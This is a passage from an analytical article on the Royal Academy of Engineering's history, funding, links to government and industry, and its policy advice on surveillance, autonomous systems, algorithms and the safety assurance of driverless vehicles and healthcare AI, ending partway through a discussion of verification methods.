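# The Royal Academy of Engineering and its policy work on AI and autonomous systems

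## What the Academy is and how it acts on AI

The Royal Academy of Engineering (the Academy) is the United Kingdom's national academy for engineering. It is a charity that funds research, awards prizes and advises government. Most of its expertise comes from its Fellows, engineers who are elected to the Academy and work for it unpaid. Since 2007 it has advised ministers, regulators and Parliament on surveillance technology, autonomous machines and artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that advice concerns how to show that such systems are safe and who is responsible when they fail. The Academy cannot license, inspect or ban anything, so its advice has an effect only as far as officials and companies choose to act on it.

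### From Fellowship to Academy

The Academy began as the Fellowship of Engineering. Prince Philip convened its first meeting at Buckingham Palace on 11 June 1976, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *The Academy's history*. Its first President was Lord Hinton of Bankside, who had led Britain's early nuclear power programme. All 130 founding Fellows were men, and the first woman joined in 1982. The Fellowship received a royal charter on 17 May 1983. Over the same years it became more independent of the Council of Engineering Institutions, the federation of professional bodies with which it was first associated. It became the Royal Academy of Engineering on 16 March 1992.

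Fellows nominate candidates and review one another's nominations, and the annual general meeting elects those who pass review. The meeting on 23 September 2026 elected 75 people, according to UKERC (2026), an energy research centre whose co-director was one of them. The Academy's President, Sir John Lazar, said the whole community numbered over 1,700. Fellows also control the organisation by electing 13 trustees from among themselves, and these trustees may co-opt two more. Lazar, who took office in September 2024, is the first technology entrepreneur to lead one of the UK's national academies. The chief executive, Dame Tamara Finkelstein, joined from government.

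### Money and independence

The Academy had an income of £71.8 million in the year to 31 March 2025. Its core grant from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) supplied £42.9 million of that, or 60%, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Annual report and accounts 2024/25*. The 60% figure understates the dependence. Two further DSIT grants, both for international research, bring the department's contribution to £53.7 million, about three quarters of the total. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the Academy counts government grants of every kind:

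| Year ending 31 March | Total income | Government grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £51.2m | £44.7m | 87% |
| 2022 | £48.3m | £40.7m | 84% |
| 2023 | £57.1m | £47.5m | 83% |
| 2024 | £208.2m | £200.0m | 96% |
| 2025 | £71.8m | £56.7m | 79% |

The jump in 2024 comes from a single £150 million payment for a climate research programme, which the Academy will spend over many years. Excluding 2024, the government's share has gradually fallen, though it is still very high.

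DSIT, the Academy's biggest funder, is also in charge of AI policy and so is the main recipient of the Academy's advice on AI. The trustees list a loss of government funding among their most significant risks. Their remedies include regular contact with government by the President and chief executive, and "demonstrating impact in areas of national need". The Academy's free reserves, which it can spend on anything it likes, were £5.0 million, enough to cover less than a month of its spending. The Academy therefore has good reason to be useful to ministers, and will probably explain how a policy could work better more often than it calls for the policy's withdrawal.

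However, a minister who cut the grant over an awkward report would mainly hurt researchers whom the department wants to support. Policy work and public engagement together accounted for £7.4 million of the £65.5 million that the Academy and its subsidiaries spent on charitable activities. Most of the rest went on research and innovation, much of it in grants to universities.

Industry influences the Academy less through money than through people. The Royal Academy of Engineering estimates that Fellows gave 25,000 hours of unpaid work in 2024/25, and many Fellows run or work for engineering and technology companies. Their advice is valuable because few people outside such companies have had to get a complicated machine approved for use. Their jobs also give some of them a stake in the rules under discussion. A Fellow with a conflict of interest may not take part in a decision on a grant or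 award, and Fellows who act for the Academy in other ways must follow its general policy on conflicts.

The Academy has close ties to the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, which is one of its corporate partners, in the same tier as the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. DeepMind and the Hg Foundation, a charity, support a scheme to give up to 120 undergraduates from disadvantaged backgrounds a research placement in AI. The scheme brought in just under £1 million in 2024/25, or 1.4% of the Academy's income. In 2024, DeepMind also won the MacRobert Award, the Academy's main prize for innovation, for its weather forecasting system GraphCast. There is no sign that the scheme influenced the award, but anyone reading the Academy's views on how to regulate AI companies should know about both.

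### How the Academy gives advice

The Academy's longer reports usually come from a working group of Fellows and outside specialists, who take evidence and agree on recommendations with the help of staff. The Academy also writes shorter responses to government consultations and submits written evidence to parliamentary committees, which normally publish it. On average 55 of the Academy's 247 staff worked on policy and external affairs in 2024/25.

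Since 2019 the Academy has published much of its work on AI under the name of the National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC), a partnership of professional engineering bodies that it leads. That year the NEPC began a project on the safety and ethics of autonomous systems. The NEPC is meant to give policymakers one place to go for engineering advice. An official with a question about driverless vehicles might otherwise have to approach the mechanical, electrical, civil and computing bodies separately.

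*Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the National Engineering Policy Centre's 2023 response to a government consultation, describes the NEPC as a partnership of 43 organisations with 450,000 engineers between them. BCS, the professional body for computing, led a roundtable on AI safety on 5 June 2023 with experts from several sectors. The Office for AI, the government unit working on the policy, attended, so officials heard the arguments before they received them in writing. BCS led a second discussion on what the government's principles for AI would mean for disadvantaged groups. The NEPC then combined the results with the views of its own working group on autonomous systems. The Academy, a society of 1,700 eminent engineers, would have found it harder to cover that range alone. The response gives the opinions of the specialists who took part, not those of all 450,000 engineers.

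The Academy's policy fellowships let officials discuss a question from their own job with engineers in universities and industry. A Policy Fellow is usually a civil servant or regulator and need not be a Fellow of the Academy. The scheme began with five people in 2019 and had reached 105 by the end of 2025, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Policy Fellowships Programme Annual Report 2025* (2025). Of these, 35 came from UK government departments and 28 from public bodies and regulators. The 20 who took part in 2025 met 181 engineers.

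Only one of those 20 had a question about AI. Anjali Bhatt, a project manager at the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which runs large research facilities, wanted a policy framework for using AI safely and accountably in space science. Most of the others worked on energy, transport or economic growth. Participants speak well of the scheme. Frank Hemmes, head of enforcement at the energy regulator Ofgem, doubted that without it he would have volunteered to design his new team's operating model. Finkelstein took part while in government and met a Fellow whose experience changed her approach to a large construction project. These testimonials come from people who enjoyed the programme, so they are weak evidence of its effect on policy, but they do show that it could plausibly influence policy by helping officials learn which engineer to call.

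### Research posts and prizes

The Academy made more than 1,300 grants and awards in 2024/25, worth £31.5 million. Its Research Fellowships each support an early-career engineer for five years. Twelve new awards in 2023/24 brought the number of researchers supported to 100, according to the Academy's *Annual report and accounts 2023/2024*. Oxford University announced three more fellows in October 2026 in *Oxford researchers awarded prestigious Royal Academy of Engineering Fellowships* (2026). Some posts serve defence and intelligence, such as the research chair in sensor networks for military intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance that the Academy launched in 2023/24 with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government body.

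More senior researchers can hold a Chair in Emerging Technologies. By the Academy's count, the programme's researchers raised £140 million in further funding, supported 357 team members and created 14 companies over the five years to 2025. These totals are respectable, but there is no comparison to judge them against, and people good enough to win a chair would probably have raised a lot of money anyway.

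One holder, Themis Prodromakis, works on the electronics beneath AI and has also contributed directly to the Academy's policy work. His Centre for Electronics Frontiers and the Royal Academy of Engineering produced a taxonomy that divides AI into five layers, so that researchers and policymakers can tell which part of a system they are dealing with:

- Hardware is the physical components, such as semiconductor devices.
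- The functional layer holds the basic mathematical operations, from calculator-style arithmetic to networks of artificial neurons.
- The computational layer labels data, so that a machine can pick out meaningful units in speech or images.
- The semantic layer predicts how complex systems will develop and extends earlier learning to new situations.
- Agency is the layer at which a machine works with goals and evaluates its own actions.

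The taxonomy places the main ethical problems in the top layer, where autonomy is greatest. It usefully shows that a rule about chips and a rule about an AI agent's permissions act on different things. It works less well for current AI models, because one trained network may do the work of the three upper layers at once. Its makers concede that the boundaries between layers are blurred.

The best-known award connected with the Academy is the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, worth £500,000. The 2025 prize went to Yoshua Bengio, Bill Dally, Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield, Jensen Huang, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li for "seminal contributions to the advancement of Modern Machine Learning". The Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering Foundation's *Report and Accounts 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2025* (2025) credits them jointly with advances in algorithms, hardware and datasets. Huang and Dally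 are known for their work on processors at Nvidia, and Li built a large collection of labelled images. The other four worked on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, a fear that LeCun publicly dismisses.

The foundation behind the prize is a separate charity, but the Academy is its sole member, roughly equivalent to a sole shareholder in company law. The Academy's President sits on the foundation's board by right. The Academy includes the foundation in its group accounts, provides its staff and offices for a fee, and shared a chief executive with it in 2024/25. The foundation's own trustees take all its material decisions. Their chair, Lord Vallance, was also the government's science minister when he announced the 2025 prize, which further ties the Academy to the government it advises. The foundation's £27 million in donations came from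 industrial companies, including BAE Systems, Shell and Sony but not Nvidia.

### Automation, autonomy and safety cases

The Academy's reports depend on distinctions that everyday speech tends to blur. An automated system carries out fixed functions without an operator, as a lift does when it goes to the fourth floor after someone presses the button. An autonomous system adapts to its circumstances and selects its own actions. For example, a driverless taxi that comes up behind a double-parked van has to decide for itself whether to wait or pull round it. The Academy's 2009 report on autonomous systems divided this range into four grades of control.

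AI covers technologies that to some degree mimic human intelligence or decision-making. A chess program counts, even if its programmers wrote every rule it follows. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a system's behaviour comes from data. An email filter can learn to recognise junk from messages that people have marked as junk. The National Engineering Policy Centre points out that AI need not be autonomous, although most autonomous systems rely on it. Software that uses machine learning to find a suspicious shadow on an X-ray, but leaves the diagnosis to a doctor, is not autonomous.

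The NEPC also asks whether a system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, or may behave in unexpected ways. These are separate properties, because a deterministic neural network can still surprise its makers when it receives an input they never tested. Some systems also keep learning in use, so earlier test results may no longer describe how they behave.

Assurance means producing evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A car's yearly roadworthiness test is a modest example. A safety case presents such evidence as a written argument covering the hazards in a particular setting, the seriousness of the risk, and the measures that control it. For a robot lawnmower, one hazard is a child's foot under the blade. The manufacturer might argue that the blade stops whenever the machine tips or touches something, and support this with measurements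 of the stopping time. This argument would hold for a fenced garden but might fail in a public park.

An inspector can read and check the rule that stops the mower's blade if programmers wrote it. A mower that has learned from photographs to recognise feet has no such rule to read, so the inspector has to rely largely on tests. Those tests will have covered only some of the feet, shoes and long grass the mower will meet.

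## Reports on surveillance and autonomous machines, and evidence to Parliament, 2007 to 2018

### Privacy and surveillance

The Academy published its first report in this field, *Dilemmas of Privacy and Surveillance*, in March 2007. A working group under Nigel Gilbert, a sociologist at the University of Surrey, wrote it while the government was preparing a national identity card. The group argued that engineers could design services to protect privacy, so that people would not always have to give it up for security or convenience.

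Much of this depended on the difference between identification and authentication. Identification establishes who someone is, while authentication, in the group's sense, establishes only that they have a right to something. A ticket barrier has to check that a passenger has paid, but it doesn't need a name. The group recommended that such services collect only what they need to check entitlement, and that any organisation wanting to know a customer's identity should have to justify it. Paper tickets happened to protect privacy, but a smartcard linked to a bank account can record every journey, so its designers have to build privacy in.

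The group also wanted organisations to plan for database failures and compensate the people affected. It called for stronger powers for the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, and for prison sentences for serious misuse of data. In October 2007 the tax authority lost two discs holding the details of 25 million people. The following year, probably more because of this loss than because of the Academy's work, Parliament gave the Commissioner the power to impose fines and provided for prison sentences. Ministers never brought the provision for prison sentences into force.

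### The 2009 roundtable on autonomous systems

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems*, published in August 2009, is the record of a roundtable. It contains no experiments or survey and leaves most of its questions unanswered. Natasha McCarthy (2009), in a blog post also titled *Autonomous Systems*, described compiling the report from the meeting's presentations and discussions. The 15 participants included computer scientists, defence researchers, a Highways Agency official and engineers from industry. The participant list includes no carmaker or insurer, although insurance was one of the obstacles that most worried the group.

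The report sets out four grades of control:

- In a controlled system, such as an ordinary car, a human has full or partial control.
- A supervised system, such as a programmed lathe, does what its operator has instructed.
- An automatic system, such as a lift, carries out fixed functions without an operator.
- An autonomous system adapts, learns and makes something like decisions.

The group treated these as points on a continuum. The scale measures both how little the human does and whether the machine learns, so X-ray software that learns but leaves the diagnosis to a doctor has no obvious place on it. The Academy also did not keep to the scale. Its *Innovation in autonomous systems* (2015), a summary of a later event, counts a domestic washing machine as a type of autonomous system, although it would be automatic under the 2009 definitions.

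The higher a machine is on the scale, the harder it is to say who is responsible for it. The participants agreed that people would always be involved somewhere, but after an injury it may be unclear whether the designer, manufacturer, programmer or user is responsible. Their hardest case was a surgical robot that has learned from past use. If it cuts in the wrong place, the cause may be many earlier operations rather than anything one person did. Surgeons are usually held responsible when a procedure goes wrong, and the group believed that this mismatch between responsibility and cause had already kept adaptive robots out of operating theatres. At the launch, Chris Elliott, a consultant who had contributed to the report, said, "The law is built around causes, and struggles with systems." Experientia, a design consultancy, quoted the remark in *Are we ready for the Autonomous Age?*, its digest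 of the coverage in New Scientist.

The group asked, but did not decide, whether some machines should have no manual override, since a panicking operator can make matters worse. It also asked how the law would treat a person whose memory or judgement depended partly on an autonomous implant.

Its sharpest criticism was that people compare autonomous machines with "the paradigm of perfection" rather than with whatever the machines will replace. Every technology fails sometimes, and the group argued that it would be counterproductive to keep a machine out of use because of its failures if it fails less often than a human operator. Will Stewart, another participant, predicted at the launch that the public would forgive a machine less readily than a person. A botched operation by a robot might provoke a "yuk factor" that a surgeon's mistake would not.

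This is a good argument about averages, but it omits the risk that a fault in one driverless car may be present in every car running the same software, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. A lower accident rate is a strong reason to allow a machine, but a regulator can't use it to decide what to do about such a fault.

### Driverless vehicles

The group expected road vehicles to first gain systems that warn the driver, and then systems that act on some of the warnings, such as self-parking. Vehicles would next exchange information with one another and with the highway's operators. The last stage was the automated highway, on which a single system would manage speeds, distances and routes. The group thought convoys of heavy lorries were closer than driverless cars.

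Most of the social problems in the report follow from that last stage. An automated highway might have to close some routes to older cars, and replacing the national fleet could take ten years. Automatic trains work best on a metro with one operator, so roads full of privately owned cars would be much harder to automate. The cars would also record where people went and how they drove. Insurers might use these records to assign blame for most crashes, but drivers would lose some privacy.

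Warning and assistance systems did come first, but later developments did not follow the predicted sequence. Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, runs its cars on ordinary streets among human drivers, with no automated highway, and lorry convoys are not yet common on British motorways. The group had reasonably said that the order was not fixed, but it expected autonomy to be built mainly into roads rather than, as happened, into cars. By 2015 the Academy's view had shifted. Its event summary that year identified the main difficulty as sharing the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, but still described the technology as no great leap from the cars of the day. That was too optimistic, because coping with those people was most of the technical problem. The NEPC returned to transport in a 2020 report.

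The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. A company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, must answer to the authorities for how each type of vehicle drives. A person at the wheel while the car drives itself cannot be prosecuted for its driving, but can be for matters such as insurance. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for running the vehicle. An Act of 2018 requires the insurer to compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Together these rules avoid much of Elliott's problem, because victims and the authorities know whom to approach before anyone has found the cause of a crash.

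The 2024 Act also deals with the complaint about perfection. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone, but it is well short of perfection. The Academy had asked the right questions 15 years earlier, but the answers came largely from a review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that propose law reforms, and there is no clear link between the roundtable and the Act.

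Waymo's record shows why the choice of comparison matters. According to the company's own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where they operate. Suppose that several of those cars still drove into the same stretch of road closed for construction, and a regulator then barred the whole fleet from motorways.

A member of the 2009 roundtable might call this the old double standard, because a safer driver loses access to the road over an incident that hurt nobody. A regulator might reply that it would be wrong to ignore several cars making the same mistake at the same place.

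### Care at home

The group thought smart homes and artificial companions were much closer to everyday use than driverless cars, yet had been debated far less. A smart home might learn an older person's habits and raise the alarm if they did not get out of bed, or order food when the fridge was empty. Artificial companions ranged from robot babysitters in Japanese shopping centres to an online counselling programme approved by NICE, the health service's advisory body. Such systems could let people stay in their homes for longer, but could also give relatives and nurses a reason to visit less often. The group wanted someone to ask older people which of these they expected.

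Consent is difficult because some users have failing memories or limited understanding. They may not grasp what a monitoring system does, and may find it hard to refuse one that a doctor proposes. An artificial companion that appears to have feelings, or gives reminders in a recording of a familiar voice, may also deceive a vulnerable person into believing somebody is there, even if nobody tells them so. The group objected to leaving such choices to programmers, who tend to assume that users understand computers as well as they do.

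The report does not settle whether the patient, the doctor or the company running the system should control the data, though each has a claim to it. A doctor may need a record of falls to treat someone, but that person may not want their children or an insurer to see it. This part of the report has aged better than the part on roads because it depends less on predicting which machines would come into use. The companions that became popular were mostly chatbots on phones, and the report's concern about deception applies to them with little change.

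### Whether debate causes delay

The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify failing to guard against it. The group warned against applying it "too liberally", with a moratorium wherever the public showed concern. It pointed out that people had objected to railways and heart transplants, which both proved useful. But these examples are all successes. Asbestos had advantages too, and the people who worried about it early were right. The railways also flourished under the supervision of an inspectorate, which Parliament created in 1840, ten years after the first intercity line opened.

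In New Scientist, Sumit Paul-Choudhury asked whether a debate was necessary or would merely hold up technologies with a lot to offer. According to the report, the lack of rules was already causing delay. Nobody could insure a highly autonomous vehicle in 2009, because no legal framework existed for one. The group therefore wanted government to consider regulation early, to avoid stalling the technology.

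That answer is convincing on insurance, and it refutes the idea that silence would have been quicker. But it overstates how much the law was holding back. Nevada passed a law to allow driverless cars in 2011, but Waymo did not open fully driverless rides to the general public until 2020, because for most of that time the cars weren't ready.

### The robotics and AI inquiry of 2016

In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI, after the government had failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The Academy's written evidence (ROB0042) was one of 67 submissions, and the committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), cites it in three places. The Academy saw public dialogue as a way to tackle misconceptions, and it urged the government to do more to start one so that social, legal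 and ethical concerns got a timely response. It was also among the witnesses who questioned whether funding for robotics was sufficient.

The committee's two main proposals came from sources other than the Academy. The first was a standing Commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge and the innovation charity Nesta had called for a commission. The second was a leadership council for robotics, which a group of academics and industrialists had proposed in 2014 and ministers had promised in 2015. The Academy's evidence is closest to a smaller recommendation, that the commission should run a wide programme of public dialogue, though several other witnesses had asked for much the same thing.

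Ministers did not set up the commission, replying in 2017 that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the subject, but the two academies' report did not cover algorithms in general. Later that year the government announced an industry-led AI Council, an Office for AI and a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was to advise on governance.

### The algorithms inquiry of 2017 and 2018

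The same committee next examined the use of algorithms to make decisions about people. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2017), submitted that April, the Academy warned against assuming that algorithms are nearly perfect, and against letting people who do not understand AI introduce it. Its remedies were practical:

- Organisations should record where their data came from, how they processed it and what its limits are.
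- Software should keep logs, so that people can challenge a decision.
- Regulators should be able to check a system's properties without seeing personal data.
- Government should set an example by applying standards to its own algorithms.

The submission is weaker on bias. It reasonably blames poor data and careless deployment, but then suggests that designers could remove existing biases by making systems independent of age, gender or ethnicity. Removing a characteristic from the data does not make a system independent of it. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), from the hearing on 14 November, Louise Amoore of Durham University described American research on algorithms that predict the outcome of trials. Researchers had removed race from the data, but the algorithm still picked up substitutes for it, such as patterns in postcodes.

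Nick Jennings, a professor of AI at Imperial College London, spoke for the Academy at that hearing, having represented the Royal Society at the 2016 inquiry. Amoore had argued that bias is intrinsic to algorithms because an algorithm has to give some information more weight than other information to work at all. Jennings disagreed, saying that a learning algorithm is neutral until someone trains it badly. As Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute pointed out, they were partly using "bias" in two senses, since a system can favour some cases over others without discriminating unfairly.

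Jennings said the organisation that had trained the algorithm and was using it should answer for a discriminatory job advertisement, not the researcher who had released a general method for anyone to download. The Academy's written evidence, however, describes responsibility for safe operation as moving from the operator to the designer. These positions are consistent only if "designer" includes the company that trains the system. That company is often not the one that uses it, and neither statement covers how the two should divide the blame.

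He also opposed a single regulator for algorithms. If software recommends a bad electricity tariff, he argued, the energy regulator should deal with it, because a general regulator would constantly have to consult the specialists. Amoore objected that algorithms move from one field to another, citing one built to detect casino fraud that was later used to identify possible future criminals. Jennings accepted that developers often reuse their methods this way. His approach is still more workable for a tariff, but it leaves a gap when no regulator considers a system its responsibility.

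The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) quotes the Academy near the beginning, on the opportunity to combine human and machine intelligence. Its proposals include a public list of the significant algorithms in central government and a review of how each main sector regulator oversees algorithms. Both are consistent with what the Academy had advised, but the committee's summary does not attribute them to it.

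The government published its reply on 10 September 2018, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision making* (2018). Some of what followed resembled the Academy's advice. In 2021 the government published a standard form for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reviewed bias in 2020 but never received the statutory footing ministers had planned for it.

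### The Lords committee and the automation inquiry

The Academy also gave evidence in 2017 to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, rejected a blanket law on AI for the time being in favour of relying on existing sector regulators. Jennings had told the Commons much the same, but many experts held that view, so the agreement is poor evidence of the Academy's influence.

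In July 2018 the Academy responded to an inquiry into automation and work by the Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee. *Automation and the Future of Work* presents the views of Engineering the Future, an alliance of 38 professional bodies, and draws on two roundtables and a workshop. According to the response, machines will take over routine parts of jobs more often than whole jobs. It recommends retraining, independent advice for small firms and a national programme to show business leaders what automation can do. It also raises the concern that a "robot tax" might discourage firms from automating laborious work.

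Some of its evidence is thin. It cites an analysis for Northern Ireland, in which 400,000 jobs might go and 600,000 appear, to show that automation could create more jobs than it destroys. Northern Ireland had fewer than 900,000 people in work at the time, so the forecast implies the loss of nearly half of all jobs there. That needs more explanation than a footnote. The suggestion that a taxi driver might retrain as a call centre worker was also unlucky, because software now answers many calls.

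The business committee reported in 2019. It too opposed a robot tax, and complained that Britain had too few robots. The closest tax measure to a response was a two-year allowance for new plant and machinery of all kinds. The Treasury introduced it in 2021 to revive investment after the pandemic, and nothing connects it to the engineers' submission.

On regulation, the 2018 evidence is somewhat closer to Amoore's position. It describes Britain's regulators as confined to narrow sectors and designed mainly to regulate human behaviour, while autonomous systems cross sectors and replace human decisions. The engineers still wanted to work within existing frameworks, but they now argued that government should require regulators to cooperate and pay for the engineers and social scientists regulators would need to judge whether a machine's decision was correct.

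## How to show that autonomous and complex systems are safe, 2018 to 2023

### Six common problems

The engineers who gave evidence in 2018 wanted regulators to hire specialists who could judge a machine's decisions. Those specialists would also need a method, and in 2019 the NEPC began a project on the Safety and Ethics of Autonomous Systems to find one. Nick Jennings chaired the working group. Its members included Chris Elliott, who had contributed to the 2009 report; John McDermid, a specialist in software safety at the University of York; and Paul Newman, chief technical officer of the self-driving software company Oxbotica.

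The group published an overview in August 2020, after the NEPC had consulted engineers, policymakers, regulators and members of the public. The Royal Academy of Engineering announced that six problems were common to the sectors it had looked at:

- Technical: engineers need new ways to check what an autonomous system will do, alongside simulations and trials.
- Professional responsibility: standards and codes of practice have to change as engineers learn what works.
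- Regulation: the regulators of different sectors need to work together and respond quickly.
- Oversight: someone has to settle who is liable, and whether the benefits of a system justify its risks.
- Public acceptance: people should have a say before a system comes into use.
- Ethics: designers need an open and collective way to make moral choices.

Few people would object to any of these. The technical problem matters most because regulators can't weigh benefits against a risk that nobody knows how to estimate.

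The airbag in a driverless delivery van is easy to test because it only has to inflate when the sensors detect a crash. The software that detects pedestrians at a zebra crossing is much harder to test because it learned to recognise them, so it has no written rule for an inspector to read.

Engineers can't test every case, so they usually test a few points and assume that the machine behaves similarly in between. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will hold 15. This assumption can fail for software that has learned from data. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that rates part of a video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, the program rates it as 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road sign.

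### Transport

The National Engineering Policy Centre's *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020) came from a single roundtable, held on 15 January 2020 with technical, legal and policy specialists. They compared four kinds of transport:

| | What machines could already do | An obstacle the participants raised |
|---|---|---|
| Road | A Nissan Leaf had driven itself 230 miles on British roads | Very little time to predict what other people will do |
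| Rail | The Docklands Light Railway had run without drivers since 1987 | Outside suppliers take months to change software |
| Sea | An uncrewed vessel, controlled from Britain, had crossed to Belgium | Secure communications over long distances |
| Air | An Airbus had taken off automatically using cameras | Countries do not accept one another's tests |

In aviation, the Ministry of Defence reportedly tested its Zephyr drone in Australia because permission was hard to get in Britain. British authorities then did not recognise the results, and getting new clearance doubled the cost.

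The comparison between road and rail is less convincing. Developers of driverless cars could change their software and load it onto a test fleet in six hours, while the same job on the railway reportedly took eight weeks, followed by 17 weeks of safety work. The study attributes the gap to who owns the software. But a test fleet has safety drivers to catch mistakes and a train full of passengers may not, so some of the extra safety work was probably justified.

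The study attributes the difficulty of testing partly to autonomous systems being non-deterministic, although deterministic systems can also behave in ways their makers did not expect. Mathematical proof, which engineers have long used for critical software, is also difficult because self-driving programs can have millions of lines of code and change constantly. The National Engineering Policy Centre concluded that proof could not yet be applied to systems that learn the whole task of driving from data. Two newer approaches help a little. "Safety of the intended functionality" deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that misidentifies a reflection as a car. "Responsibility-sensitive safety" gives formulas for quantities such as a safe following distance.

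The participants also asked how safe is safe enough. They mentioned an acceptable road risk of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, reasoning that new vehicles should not noticeably raise the death rate of a healthy young person. The study does not specify whether this is per hour, per mile or per journey, which makes a large difference. According to the study, it is hard to prove that a vehicle meets this figure before it is in wide use.

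If the limit were one death in ten million hours, the vans would have to drive for about 30 million hours without a death before their makers could be 95% confident of meeting it. That would take a fleet of 100 vans, driving day and night, about 34 years. If the software changed significantly in that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

The roundtable did not agree on a standard, or on whether ships, trains and cars should share one. It also did not resolve what a vehicle should do when the statistically safest manoeuvre would surprise other drivers. In a Royal Academy of Engineering statement released when the study came out, Newman said that such machines were "not supernatural" and would make different mistakes from people, though far fewer. He was selling the software, and his claim that it would make far fewer mistakes was still a forecast in 2020.

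A roundtable is a good way to find out that railway engineers and drone makers have the same problem, but it can't show how common the problem is or whether a proposed remedy works. Several of the study's most striking figures came from what participants had heard or experienced, without supporting data.

### Healthcare

For its second study, *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (March 2023), the National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) interviewed experts from industry, universities, government, regulators and charities during 2021. The study found no autonomous systems in healthcare, only software that advises clinicians and robots that surgeons control. That finding was too sweeping, because in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image.

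The study is better on the difference between locked and self-learning software. A locked system stays the same once it is in use, so doctors use the version that regulators assessed. However, patients may come to differ from those in the training data. During the first wave of COVID-19, programs trained on data from February to June 2020 accurately predicted which infected emergency patients would need intensive care. By 2023 the same programs did badly, because the patients arriving with the virus were so different. Self-learning software would have adapted, but nobody could have predicted its behaviour from the tests of 2020.

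Skin Analytics, whose software looks for skin cancer, takes a middle course by locking each version, retraining the software on new data, and testing it again before release. This seems sensible as long as the disease changes more slowly than the company can test. According to the study, regulators of self-learning systems were likely to rely much more on monitoring after approval.

Different people also need different evidence:

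- Patients, who bear most of the risk, need an explanation they can follow and may want to know that clinicians will still be available. The wider public tends to want large clinical trials.
- Clinicians need to understand how the software reached its result before they accept responsibility for acting on it. They also want it to leave room for contact with patients.
- Hospital managers need to see that it fits the hospital's routine and brings some benefit, such as shorter stays or lower costs.
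- Developers need to know that there is a medical need for the product.

The National Engineering Policy Centre suggested rewriting the safety case for each audience. That could help if the version for patients keeps the failure rates and isn't promotional.

Clinicians are in the most awkward position. A doctor may fear being sued for wrongly overruling the software, and so may follow its advice against their own judgement. This would make the human check in the safety case weaker than it looks. Automation can also remove a check that nobody had written down. For example, a nurse who adjusts a patient's pain relief also notices other things about the patient, which an automatic pump does not.

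In a 2018 survey of 2,000 people, 48% opposed using automated systems in healthcare decisions. But when researchers tried out an automatic drug-delivery system, patients were positive because they assumed that anything the NHS used must be safe. So patients may never ask for evidence of safety, which puts more of the burden on regulators. The study's account of what patients need comes from experts and earlier research like this, and interviews with patients might have produced a different list.

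The study's firmest recommendation is that regulators should refuse a product if its developers can't obtain data representative of the people it is for. This would protect groups that the data leaves out. It might also deny people with rare diseases a tool that works better than what they have, and the study does not address this.

The NEPC had also planned a study of social media, but its healthcare study was only the second in the series and came more than two years after the first.

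### Three standards and a delivery van

On 28 April 2022 the Academy held a workshop for regulators, standards bodies, companies and academics to discuss three standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body. All three standards are meant to apply to any autonomous system, whether a vehicle or a piece of software. The Academy reported on the workshop in March 2023.

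P7001, a standard the IEEE (2022) had published the month before the workshop, covers transparency. It sets out measurable levels, so that a buyer can specify one before the system is built and an assessor can check it afterwards. The right level depends on who needs the information. If the van hits someone, an accident investigator needs a record of what its sensors detected and what it decided to do. A pedestrian only needs to know, in plain language, whether it is going to stop.

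The IEEE standard P7009 covers fail-safe design, meaning how a system should behave when part of it fails and nobody is there to take over. A driverless van that loses a camera, for example, might pull in at the side of the road, but stopping immediately would be a poor choice on a level crossing. The standard offers methods for designing and measuring such responses, but each sector has to decide what counts as safe enough. The IEEE published the final version in July 2024 (IEEE, 2024).

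P2817 is a guide to verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. It helps developers combine five kinds of evidence, and the van example shows why they would need more than one. The figures below are illustrative.

Formal proof can establish that the van never drives too fast to stop within the distance it can see. Suppose it travels at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), takes half a second to react, and slows by 6 metres per second every second:

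stopping distance = (13.4 × 0.5) + 13.4² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 22 metres

A proof can cover every possible speed, which no set of tests could do. But it depends on its assumptions. On wet leaves the brakes might be half as effective, and the van would need 37 metres to stop. The proof also does not show that the van will recognise a pedestrian.

Simulation lets developers test situations that are too dangerous or rare to stage, such as a child running out from behind a lorry in low sun. They can repeat the scene thousands of times in different weather. But simulated rain may not interfere with a camera the way real rain does.

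Statistical methods estimate how often the van fails. If it meets 3,000 pedestrians and misses none, its makers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, provided those pedestrians are typical. A van that meets 200 pedestrians a day could still miss about one every five days.

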